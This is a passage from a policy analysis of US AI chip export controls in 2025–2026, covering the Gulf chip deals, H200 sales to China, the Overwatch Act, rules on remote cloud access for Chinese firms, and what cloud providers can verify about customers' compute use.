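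BIS had only suspended enforcement of the rule, although Bean describes it as formally rescinded. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 left the rule in this state. CustomsMobile, a site that republishes trade regulations, still carried wording on country quotas in August. BIS now enforces the worldwide licence requirement only for certain groups of countries, chiefly those that raise concerns about national security, missiles or arms embargoes, and for companies with Chinese parents, wherever those companies are. Buyers in Poland or Switzerland generally need no licence, but a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia needs one.

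The rule on Chinese parents dates from November 2023, but Mondaq suggests that some exporters may have thought BIS had suspended it too. The rule is important for a coalition because controls based only on location would let a Chinese company build its largest data centre just outside China. To apply the parent rule, sellers have to find out who ultimately owns a customer, which is much harder than checking a delivery address.

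### Chip deals with the Gulf states

The Trump administration has negotiated access country by country instead of setting a common quota. The UAE has money, land and energy for large data centres, and in May 2025 it signed an AI cooperation framework with the United States. It also promised to match its domestic investments with investments in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Even if a GB300 is only as powerful as a B200, each company's allowance exceeded the Diffusion Rule's ordinary quota for a whole country.

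The UAE received much broader access in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets UAE government agencies and approved companies import advanced AI chips without a licence. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) reproduces the list of approved companies, which names G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The list sets no limit on the number of chips. Other companies in the UAE still need a licence or a place on the list, and approved companies are still subject to bans on military and certain other uses.

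G42 and Core42 keep their automatic approval only until 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply again. This deadline gives the US government leverage that a permanent exemption would not have provided, but that leverage will shrink as the two companies install more chips before April.

The Federal Register notice bases the exemption on the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its investment in the US and its own export controls. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE to help look for diversion. These are reasonable grounds for closer cooperation, but they differ from those of the Diffusion Rule, which judged every operator by published standards and tried to keep most computing power in allied states. The UAE rule depends on a political relationship and lets approved companies install chips in the UAE without adding any elsewhere.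 The matching investment promise may bring more data centres to the United States, but it sets no ratio for the chips.

Private bargaining can be quick and take account of a country's circumstances, but it is a poor basis for a coalition because each partner can point to the better terms that another received. Japan, for example, might refuse to limit its companies' sales to a Gulf state where American companies can already sell without limit.

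### The rule on H200 sales to China

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell some advanced chips to China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under the revision, officials consider license applications for certain chips case by case instead of presuming to refuse them. It covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if they were already on sale in the United States. These limits include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X but exclude Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

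The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order for advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from American users. Its shipments of a product to China, measured in TPP, cannot exceed half of what it has shipped to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The buyer cannot be a military user and must screen anyone who rents the chips. The exporter must also tell BIS about planned remote users in China and seven other places.

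If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users, it could ask to sell 500,000 to China. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so that would be about 7.9 billion TPP, ten times what the Diffusion Rule would have let ordinary buyers in Poland install over three years. The limit is cumulative, so it stops rising once American customers switch to newer chips. It keeps China's supply of each approved model below that of the United States, but it does not cap China's total, because BIS could approve another model later.

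The test for American supply also mentions foundry capacity but not high-bandwidth memory, which was probably scarcer when BIS wrote the rule. The requirement not to delay American orders should cover memory indirectly, but officials would have to know how Nvidia would otherwise have used it. Nvidia has that information, but it also has a financial interest in what officials conclude.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes refusal for chips sent from other countries. An H200 packaged in Taiwan therefore has to enter the United States for testing before it can go to China, which gives the US government a chance to collect a tariff on it. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government at the same time raised tariffs on chips in the same performance range. BIS also still presumes refusal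 for Chinese companies' data centres outside China, so a Chinese company may have a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Singapore.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued that sales under these conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem (BIS, 2026). Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security took the perspective of the allies, whom Washington was asking to restrict their own companies. He summarized the situation as "discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington," according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy.

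The rule has led to few chip sales so far. The government granted licences in May 2026, but Nvidia said that they had attracted little interest, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of the company's data-centre revenue in the second quarter. A generous licensing policy does not bring chips to a country if the buyers there, or their government, do not want them.

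### The Overwatch Act

The Overwatch Act, part of the defence bill that was still before Congress on 9 December 2026, would limit the president's freedom to loosen the H200 rule. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says in a statement carried by WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026) that it would keep the present ban on selling the most advanced chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that this would cover Blackwell chips (Shepardson and Freifeld).

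For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that a sale would not reduce American supply, divert foundry capacity, break the rules on who may use the chips and for what purpose, or help unauthorised people gain remote access. It could not give blanket approvals. McGuire says the department would also have to require licences for remote access to AI chips.

The supply provision comes from Banks's earlier GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China and other adversaries. The Senate passed it in 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final law. BIS then adopted much of the idea in the H200 rule. The Overwatch Act would make it a legal duty and require a report to Congress, so officials would have to defend each certification outside the administration.

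An earlier House version went further by treating chip sales somewhat like arms sales. Congress would have had 30 days to review a proposed licence and could have blocked it by passing a joint resolution. Banks's summary of the December bill mentions certification but no power to block licences, while Shepardson and Freifeld report more broadly that the bill would give Congress power over advanced chip exports. Even with the power to block licences, Congress would rarely stop a determined president, who could veto the resolution. Both chambers would then need a two-thirds majority to override.

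Lawmakers had worked on the chip bills for months before criticism of Nvidia's compliance and of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the bills new momentum, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The 18-month ban is short compared with the time it takes to build a rival chip industry. If the bill became law in December 2026, the ban could end in mid-2028 unless Congress or the administration extended it. Blackwell chips would no longer be Nvidia's newest by then, but a large supply could still add a great deal to China's computing power.

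### Comparing the methods

| Method | Example | What it achieves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Blackwell chips for China | Gives sellers a clear rule and cuts direct supply | Buyers turn to smugglers, rented chips or domestic suppliers |
| Quota | 790 million TPP per country | Limits a country's total while serving ordinary users | The number becomes outdated, and friendly countries resent it |
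| Licence for each sale | H200s for China | Lets officials attach conditions and respond to new facts | Political deals and lobbying can change the outcome |
| Priority for home buyers | GAIN AI Act | Protects domestic supply during shortages | Stops limiting exports once supply is plentiful |
| Share-at-home rule | 75%, 50% and 7% limits for cloud companies | Keeps most of a company's computing power in chosen countries | Foreign installations can grow as long as the total grows |

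Exemptions can let more chips into a country than its quota allows. The Diffusion Rule let each small buyer import about 1,700 H100s a year outside the country quota. BIS counted all companies with the same ultimate parent as one buyer, so a company could not get around the limit by splitting orders among its subsidiaries. But thirty unrelated companies using the full exemption could have imported about 51,000 H100s in a year, more than their country's three-year quota. If they had then rented the chips to one customer, that customer would have had a large cluster without any company exceeding its purchase limit.

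A share-at-home rule adapts better to a growing industry because governments do not have to guess how many chips the world will need. But because the limit is a percentage of each company's chips, it cannot keep any particular country below a fixed amount. A company with ten million H100s could place 700,000 in one country under the 7% limit, enough to match the New Carlisle data centre. The rule also binds only companies that accept it, so the coalition needs a separate limit for a Gulf operator with no data centres in coalition territory.

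The rule can also slow construction within the coalition. If an American company had reached the 50% limit and could not get electricity for another data centre in the United States, it could not expand in Japan or Germany either. A coalition could avoid this by keeping the 75% minimum for its members' combined territory and dropping the separate minimum for the United States. American companies could then build wherever members had power and land, and allies would have a better reason to enforce the rule.

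Allies would probably insist on having some of the chips on their own soil instead of renting all their computing power from the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes how, in June 2026, the US government required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut the models down for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost them without warning. A data centre in Germany would let the country keep running other models if an American provider cut off its service, though it would not have kept Anthropic's two models available.

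## How can foreign users' access to cloud computing be controlled?

A company that US law bars from buying a chip could still use it over the internet, even if every exported chip stayed where the seller said it would. Until November 2026, US export rules did little to prevent this. A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now restricts large rentals to Chinese companies from data centres outside the United States, and Congress is considering laws that could extend the restriction to data centres inside the country.

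### Why renting a chip did not count as exporting it

A cloud customer receives none of the goods, software or technology that US export controls cover, because only data and results travel. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing power in this way was not subject to its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS also considered that an American company could let foreigners use a program on its server as long as they could not download it and did not receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology.

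A Shanghai company that could not legally import one H100 could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, explains that BIS could have limited such rentals as a condition of licensing the chips for export, but historically had not done so. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales, which requires Chinese buyers to screen anyone who rents the chips, is an exception.

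BIS had less power over data centres in the United States. When Nvidia sells chips to a company in Texas, even a subsidiary of a foreign company, nothing leaves the country, so there is no export licence for BIS to attach conditions to.

### What Chinese companies have rented

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. A month later, Tencent, a Chinese technology company, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for the use of 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model. Tan cites both cases and adds that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have also sought restricted US technology through clouds in third countries. Tan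 considers such rentals legal under the law at the time, unlike diverting chips, which US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of doing.

The two deals provide very different amounts of computing power. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), Tencent's 15,000 B200s equal about 34,000 H100s. At 40% of their maximum speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in just under three months. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted training runs of that size outside the favoured countries. INF Tech's chips, if they are also B200s, would need about a year and a half for the same number of operations. INF Tech could use them to adapt an existing model, but it has far too few to train one of the largest.

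Nobody has a reliable count of the chips that Chinese companies rent. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an analysis by The Substrate suggesting that China might rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. IAPS calculates that this would increase the country's access to advanced AI compute by about 60% in 2026. That implies that China would have about 1.1 million H100 equivalents without the rentals, and that rented chips would make up more than a third of the total. The increase and the share both depend on the 670,000 estimate, but the Tencent deal alone shows that rentals can be large.

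According to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of the computing power planned for Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, so a rule against such rentals would affect them as well as local firms.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted these rentals when it took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

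The rule regulates the chips used to provide the service. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced AI chip if it knows that a data centre will use the chip to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies based in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo, and companies whose ultimate parent is based there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, gives the threshold as 12 million TPP:

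12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

A data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer after it has installed its chips needs a licence too, because BIS treats the new use as a transfer even though the chips have not moved. The requirement also covers American chips built into foreign-made servers, since BIS does not apply its usual de minimis threshold for American content. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Tencent's 15,000 B200s are about 45 times the licensing threshold, so its Japanese provider would presumably need a licence.

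The threshold is low compared with what frontier training needs. In a hundred days, 758 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or half a percent of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. But a customer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers without any of them exceeding the limit. The customer could use all 7,000 to serve finished models, since each copy needs only a few chips. Training one model on them would be harder, because the sites would have to exchange large amounts of data and BIS counts linked data centres together.

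Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social media, are exempt. The limits of this exemption may be difficult to enforce. ByteDance, for example, needs many chips to recommend videos, but it could use the same chips to train a language model. A provider would have to know how its customer was using them, and Tan notes that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor customers' work.

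BIS also required a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed (monthly, according to Stan). Amazon could therefore send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor could not. Amazon would still need a licence under the other part of the rule to rent Alibaba more than the threshold amount from that data centre.

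The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

BIS still treats purchases and rentals differently. A Chinese company needs a licence to import a single H100 but can rent about 750 abroad without one. BIS considers applications for larger rentals case by case, whereas its January policy applied a presumption of denial to chips for a Chinese company's own data centre outside China. Because the rule concerns overseas data centres and applies to exports, re-exports and transfers, it also appears not to cover rentals inside the United States.

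### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate rentals directly, including those in the United States. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could require a licence for remote access to controlled items. Providers would have to check that customers were allowed to use the chips or had a licence, and BIS could seek civil and criminal penalties against providers that did not comply. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, after an earlier version stalled in the Senate.

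The Act would allow BIS to restrict rentals of computing power but would not require it to. Tan points out that the power alone could be useful in negotiations, since the United States could threaten to use it. But if BIS wrote no rule, a Chinese company could keep renting computing power in Texas.

The House and Senate versions differ mainly in the services they cover. IAPS compares them using three categories from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology:

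- Infrastructure as a service: the customer rents machines and installs its own software, for example to train a model on 2,000 GPUs.
- Platform as a service: the customer supplies data or code, and the provider manages the machines that train or run the model.
- Software as a service: the customer uses a finished program, such as a chatbot.

The House bill defines remote access broadly enough that it appears to cover all three. The Senate bill, S. 3519, covers only infrastructure as a service. It also limits the power to items on the Commerce Control List and to a "foreign person of concern". That term covers the governments of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea, entities located or based in those countries, and people subject to their jurisdiction.

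IAPS objects that a company barred from renting bare machines could train the same model through a managed platform, using the same computing power while the provider did more of the technical work. It therefore proposes that the law also cover platform services, including any managed service that lets a customer develop, train, fine-tune or operate an AI model. This seems sensible, because otherwise providers could avoid the law by repackaging what they sell.

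Software services are a harder case, because covering them could give BIS power over who may use American AI models. The government has already tried to use such power without a clear legal basis. In June 2026 it required Anthropic to obtain licences for foreign users of two models, relying on controls on military-intelligence users. Its letter referred to sending the models out of the country, but someone who only asks a model questions does not receive its weights, so it was unclear whether the requirement applied to them. Anthropic acted as though it did. IAPS suggests that Congress could use the Act to define what BIS may and may not control, so that officials would not have to stretch other powers.

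### The provision in the defence bill

The defence bill, still before Congress on 9 December 2026, would go further than the Remote Access Security Act in one respect. According to Chris McGuire, the former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld, it would oblige the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips.

How much of the gap the law would close depends on what it requires the department to cover. If the November rule were enough to meet the obligation, the law would make the present restrictions more durable but still not cover American data centres. To cover those, it would need to give BIS authority over rentals that involve no export.

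The four cases below show how much depends on definitions. In the first three, a Chinese company wants to rent 2,000 H100s, well above the November threshold, to train a model. It could rent them in the United States, from a local company in Malaysia, or through a German subsidiary that uses a German data centre. In the fourth, an employee in Shanghai only sends questions to a finished American model.

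| Case | BIS rule in force since November | House bill | Senate bill | Defence bill, as McGuire describes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company rents in the United States | Apparently no licence needed | BIS could require a licence | BIS could require one for bare machines, but not for a managed platform | Licence needed if the obligation extends to US data centres |
| Same company rents from a Malaysian firm | Malaysian firm needs a licence | BIS could require a licence | As above | Licence needed |
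| German subsidiary rents in Germany | Provider needs a licence, because the ultimate parent is Chinese | BIS could probably require a licence | Uncertain | Depends on whether subsidiaries count |
| Employee queries a finished model | No licence for ordinary use | BIS could probably require a licence | Not covered | Probably not covered, if the obligation concerns only access to chips |

The German subsidiary is a difficult case under the Senate bill because it is neither located nor based in China. BIS could argue that China has jurisdiction over it through its parent, but the subsidiary could reply that it is a German company under German law. The November rule avoids this dispute by covering companies with a Chinese ultimate parent, and Congress could do the same.

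Renting in the United States may now be the easiest of the three ways to get 2,000 H100s. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to turn to American ones. These companies seem to have preferred foreign data centres so far, probably because US agencies can monitor activity more easily within the United States, but the new rule gives them a reason to reconsider.

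### Should renting be treated like buying?

Supporters of controls argue that forbidding chip sales makes little sense if rentals that provide the same computing power are allowed. Mike Lawler, who sponsored the House bill, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls. For training a frontier model or analysing intelligence, a rented chip works as well as an owned one. Possession matters more for uses such as autonomous weapons, which cannot depend on a distant data centre. Supporters also think that Chinese companies will value permission to buy American chips more if they cannot rent better ones elsewhere, which would strengthen Washington's bargaining position.

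Rentals are easier to cut off than sales, however, and Tan describes an argument for restraint based on this difference. The United States could leave rentals alone for now and cut them off if Chinese AI became more threatening. It could do so only once, and acting early would encourage China to build its own chips sooner. The weakness of this argument is that a company that loses access to the chips keeps the models it has already trained. A licensing system is also more flexible than a single cutoff, because officials can approve some rentals and refuse others as circumstances change.

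Foreign governments object for a different reason. An American agency can now require a licence for the Japanese provider's contract with its Chinese customer, even though the machines are in Japan. The US claims this authority because the chips remain subject to its export rules after they are sold. This principle is established for resale, and buyers who dislike the conditions can refuse American chips. But the November rule also affects chips that companies installed before the rental restriction existed. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier Chinese rentals could be challenged.

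As with foreign chip factories, the United States relies mainly on the threat of withholding future supplies. BIS says it may put companies on the Entity List. It also says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or make it harder for those countries to buy chips. These threats should work on a growing cloud company that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but they may have less effect on one that already has all the chips it needs for a seven-year contract.

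Host countries also stand to lose business. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the November rule to reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asia, especially in Malaysia (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, a South Korean news report citing Bloomberg). Some analysts fear that data centres will buy Chinese chips instead, because the suppliers would ask fewer questions about the centres' customers. Tan cites a forecast that the market for shared data-centre space will grow 42% faster in Southeast Asia than in the rest of the world over the next five to seven years, so the region could become an important market for Huawei.

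Chinese chipmakers have few chips to export now, so this is a more serious risk for the 2030s than for 2027. If Huawei supplied a data centre in Malaysia for Chinese tenants, the chips would come from the same limited production that serves China. American companies would lose sales, but Chinese users would not regain the computing power they had lost until Huawei could make more chips.

Another objection is that restrictions would deprive the United States of information about Chinese AI. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information on foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, which are technically able to observe what their customers do. The objection is stronger for rentals from Amazon or Microsoft than for rentals from a Malaysian company over which US agencies have less legal power. If Chinese companies choose non-American clouds to avoid American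 surveillance, the present market provides less intelligence than it might seem to. BIS could also require reports on the customer's activities as a condition of a licence, although a company with something to hide might then rent elsewhere.

Many individual rentals are small, as critics say. INF Tech's cluster could not train a leading model, and requiring a licence for every foreign customer would burden thousands of harmless businesses. Requiring licences only for rentals above a size threshold would avoid most of that burden. Providers would still have to find out who owns their customers and whether several customers are really one, and Tan warns that BIS already struggles to enforce its controls on hardware.

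### What allied governments can do themselves

Allied export laws would be of limited help in controlling these rentals. In the Tencent case, the customer was to use chips located in Japan, so Japan could not stop the rental by refusing an export licence for hardware. Its controls on services, like those of EU countries, are probably too narrow to cover training a commercial language model.

Governments have much firmer authority over businesses on their own territory than over those abroad. Japan could pass a law requiring data centres to obtain permission before renting large clusters to certain foreign companies. It could also make similar limits a condition of subsidies for new data centres. Japanese inspectors could enter the buildings and Japanese courts could impose fines, but BIS can do neither in Japan. Malaysia said on 12 November that it was considering a law to oversee data centres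 and the use of high-performance chips, according to 박, citing Reuters. Such a law could give Malaysia more control over its data centres and perhaps persuade Washington to relax the new licence requirement.

If one ally restricted access alone, most of the business would move to other countries. If Japan forbade the Tencent deal and no other country had a similar rule, Tencent could offer the same $1.2 billion to a provider in Thailand or the Gulf. That provider could buy 15,000 B200s, perhaps the same ones the Japanese company no longer needed. Japan would lose the revenue, and Tencent would only be delayed while it found another supplier.

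The American rule is harder to escape because it applies to the chips in any foreign country. Its reach depends on American technology remaining necessary for the best AI chips. The rule also does not cover chips inside the United States, so Chinese customers can still rent them there. An ally asked to turn away Chinese customers could reasonably object to this gap.

A coalition would need a common threshold and a common definition of who owns a customer. Its governments would also need to share records so that they could add up what each customer rents across borders. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from unrelated providers in each of 20 countries would have 14,000 in total, yet every provider could truthfully report that it had stayed below the American limit.

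## What can cloud providers check about domestic and foreign customers?

A limit on rented computing power works only if somebody notices when a customer exceeds it. Most proposals give that job to cloud providers, much as governments make banks watch for money laundering. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a provider to verify who its customers are and who owns them. Some proposals would also have providers estimate how much computing each large customer does, work out whether the customer is training a model, and report the biggest cases to the government.

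### What a provider can see without reading customers' data

Cloud providers collect a lot of information to bill customers and keep their machines running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists names, billing addresses, payment cards and the internet (IP) addresses from which customers log in. Customers can fake much of this or rent through a shell company. The number of chips they rent and the hours they use them are hard to fake, because the provider assigns the chips itself.

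Chip numbers and hours give an upper limit on how much computing a customer has done. Suppose a company rents 5,000 H100s for 60 days, and each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its top speed:

5,000 × 60 days × 86,400 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10²⁵ operations

The company may have used all of this to train one model or ten smaller ones, or it may have left half the chips idle. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors check such totals against allocation logs, billing records and usage data. They distinguish the total over a period, which matters for a limit on training runs, from the capacity a customer has at one moment, which matters for a limit on rentals.

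Providers also measure power use and traffic between servers, and some record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. These measurements give clues about the type of work a customer is running. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks, with regular exchanges between servers and little traffic to the internet. A chatbot service exchanges data with the internet all day, and its load rises and falls with the number of users.

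Classifiers can recognise these patterns well on a small scale. Heim and colleagues cite one from 2022 that sorted AI jobs on a research cluster with 95% accuracy. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine routine readings that the chips reported once a second, such as temperature and power draw. Over 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but it was less accurate on some kinds of deliberately disguised training. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of a single H200 and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

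Even 98% accuracy is too low for a provider to act on automatically. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of training runs but wrongly flagged 3.06% of other jobs. If a provider ran 10,000 jobs and 100 of them were training, the classifier would correctly flag about 99 of those and wrongly flag about 303 of the rest, so about three out of four flags would be false. The provider could avoid most false flags by first excluding jobs too small to matter. A bigger uncertainty is whether the results hold at scale, since the largest tests used eight GPUs in one server and a frontier run uses tens of thousands.

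Training and inference may also become harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and learns from the good ones, so one training run can include a lot of inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that regulators may no longer be able to rely on the distinction as models gain more of their ability from fine-tuning and from extra computation during use.

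Providers know least about a customer's purpose. They normally do not inspect code or training data, so they cannot tell whether a customer is training a model on novels or virus genomes, or what the finished model can do. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a special reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. About 32 H100s could perform that many operations in 90 days, and a provider could not distinguish a customer training such a model from others renting as many chips.

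A provider can ask customers what they are doing, but it usually has no way to check the answer. Confidential computing might eventually make this possible. A sealed part of the chip would sign a statement that, for example, the customer had run a certain safety test, without revealing the code or data. In 2024 Heim and colleagues found that these techniques were not yet fully proven in commercial use.

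### The 2024 proposal on foreign customers

In January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia broke into US government networks partly through Microsoft's cloud services, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules for identifying foreign cloud customers. The work stalled when the industry objected. The Biden administration revived it in an October 2023 executive order and published a draft rule in January 2024, which Allison and Triolo (2024) describe in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*.

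US cloud providers would have had to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers and IP addresses, and find out who ultimately owned or controlled each account. The same duties would have applied to foreign resellers, which buy cloud capacity from a US provider and rent it to others. Otherwise, a customer could have avoided the checks by renting through a reseller.

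Providers would have had to report to the Commerce Department when they or their resellers learned that a foreigner wanted to train a large AI model. The report would have covered the amount of computing, the start and end dates, the model, and the customer's cybersecurity, including past breaches. The department could also have made providers close or refuse to open an account if the customer was a malicious hacker or came from a country with a record of hacking.

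The draft rule had gaps. Heim and colleagues note that the power to bar users covered hacking but not a foreigner training a model that someone might misuse later. The rule would not have covered a Malaysian company renting out its own Nvidia chips, because such a company was neither a US provider nor a reseller. Providers would have had to fill in much of the training report from what customers chose to tell them. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS had also not settled how to define key AI terms or how to decide when to bar a user, and asked for comments on both.

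Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and officials hoped to issue the final rule that year. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025 but left the 2021 order in place, so the government still had a basis for identity checks. In spring 2026, however, cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security. According to the article, Shenzhen University had used A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud, which became known only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents.

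In January 2026, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, drafted a US House bill that would revive part of the proposal. US providers would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any with links to certain foreign entities to the intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency. The bill's title mentions AI training, but its text does not require reports of training runs. It would bar a customer only for malicious cyber activity, so a Chinese company could still rent American chips to train an ordinary commercial model.

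The BIS rule of November 2026 gives cloud providers a reason to check their largest customers, at least outside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act could lead to a similar duty within the United States.

### Why safety rules would cover domestic customers too

Export controls restrict who gets computing power, so they barely apply to a Texas company that rents chips in Texas. A safety regime deals with how computing power is used, which gives it a reason to cover domestic customers too, because a model that helps someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous if an American company trained it. Checking domestic customers also has a practical benefit, since a provider that checks only customers who say they are foreign will miss a Chinese company that opens an account through a shell company in Delaware.

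Under the 2023 order, cloud providers were to report large training runs by foreigners, while American developers reported their own. As Sastry and colleagues explain, developers also had to share the results of safety tests. Anyone who owned a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second (about 100,000 H100s running at top speed on 16-bit calculations) had to disclose it. But nobody was responsible for comparing developers' reports with their cloud providers' records. Heim and colleagues propose that providers do this, and also verify domestic customers whose use approaches the reporting threshold.

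This would probably need a new law. The rules on foreigners relied on the president's emergency economic powers, which do not cover purely domestic business. The duties on American developers relied on the Defense Production Act. That act lets the government demand information from companies, but in Heim and colleagues' view it does not let the government set up continuous monitoring.

California's legislature approved such a bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a model it covered, ask about the customer's purpose, and be able to shut down the work. The state's later law, SB 53, instead requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents.

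| Measure | Threshold | Who has to act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ operations | Developers for their own runs, cloud providers for foreigners' runs | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US draft cloud rule, January 2024 | Any foreign account, with extra reports on large training runs | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | No binding duty by spring 2026 |
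| California SB 1047 | Enough computing power to train a covered model | Operators of large clusters, for all customers | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Developers | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Developers, who must notify the European Commission | In force for these models since August 2025 |
| Gottheimer's bill | Any foreign customer | US cloud providers | Draft of January 2026 |

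Both measures in force rely on developers to report on themselves. This may work for well-known companies with a reputation to protect, but it will not reveal a developer that never reports.

KYC rules would also do little about companies that own their data centres, such as Google. The developer and the provider are then the same company, which has an obvious conflict of interest in checking itself. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests that such companies might keep the same records on their own use as a cloud provider would keep on a customer. Heim and colleagues also suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe could help, because a company can falsify the readings from its own chips but not those from an inspector's instrument. But the inspector would need access to the building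 and probably a permanent presence there.

### How large is a reportable training run?

A run of 10²⁶ operations is easy to translate into chips. If each delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run takes:

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips. Heim and colleagues estimate 60,000 because they assume each chip delivers about half as much computation. The EU's threshold is a tenth as high, so about 3,200 chips could reach it in the same time.

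No cloud provider could overlook a customer with 32,000 chips. But the customer could divide the work equally among several providers, and each would see only its own share:

| Providers | Chips at each | Operations at each in 90 days | What one provider sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10²⁶ | A run at the reporting threshold |
| 4 | 8,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | A very large customer, well below the threshold |
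| 10 | 3,200 | 10²⁵ | A large customer at a tenth of the threshold |
| 50 | 640 | 2 × 10²⁴ | A medium-sized customer, below even the BIS limit for Chinese companies |

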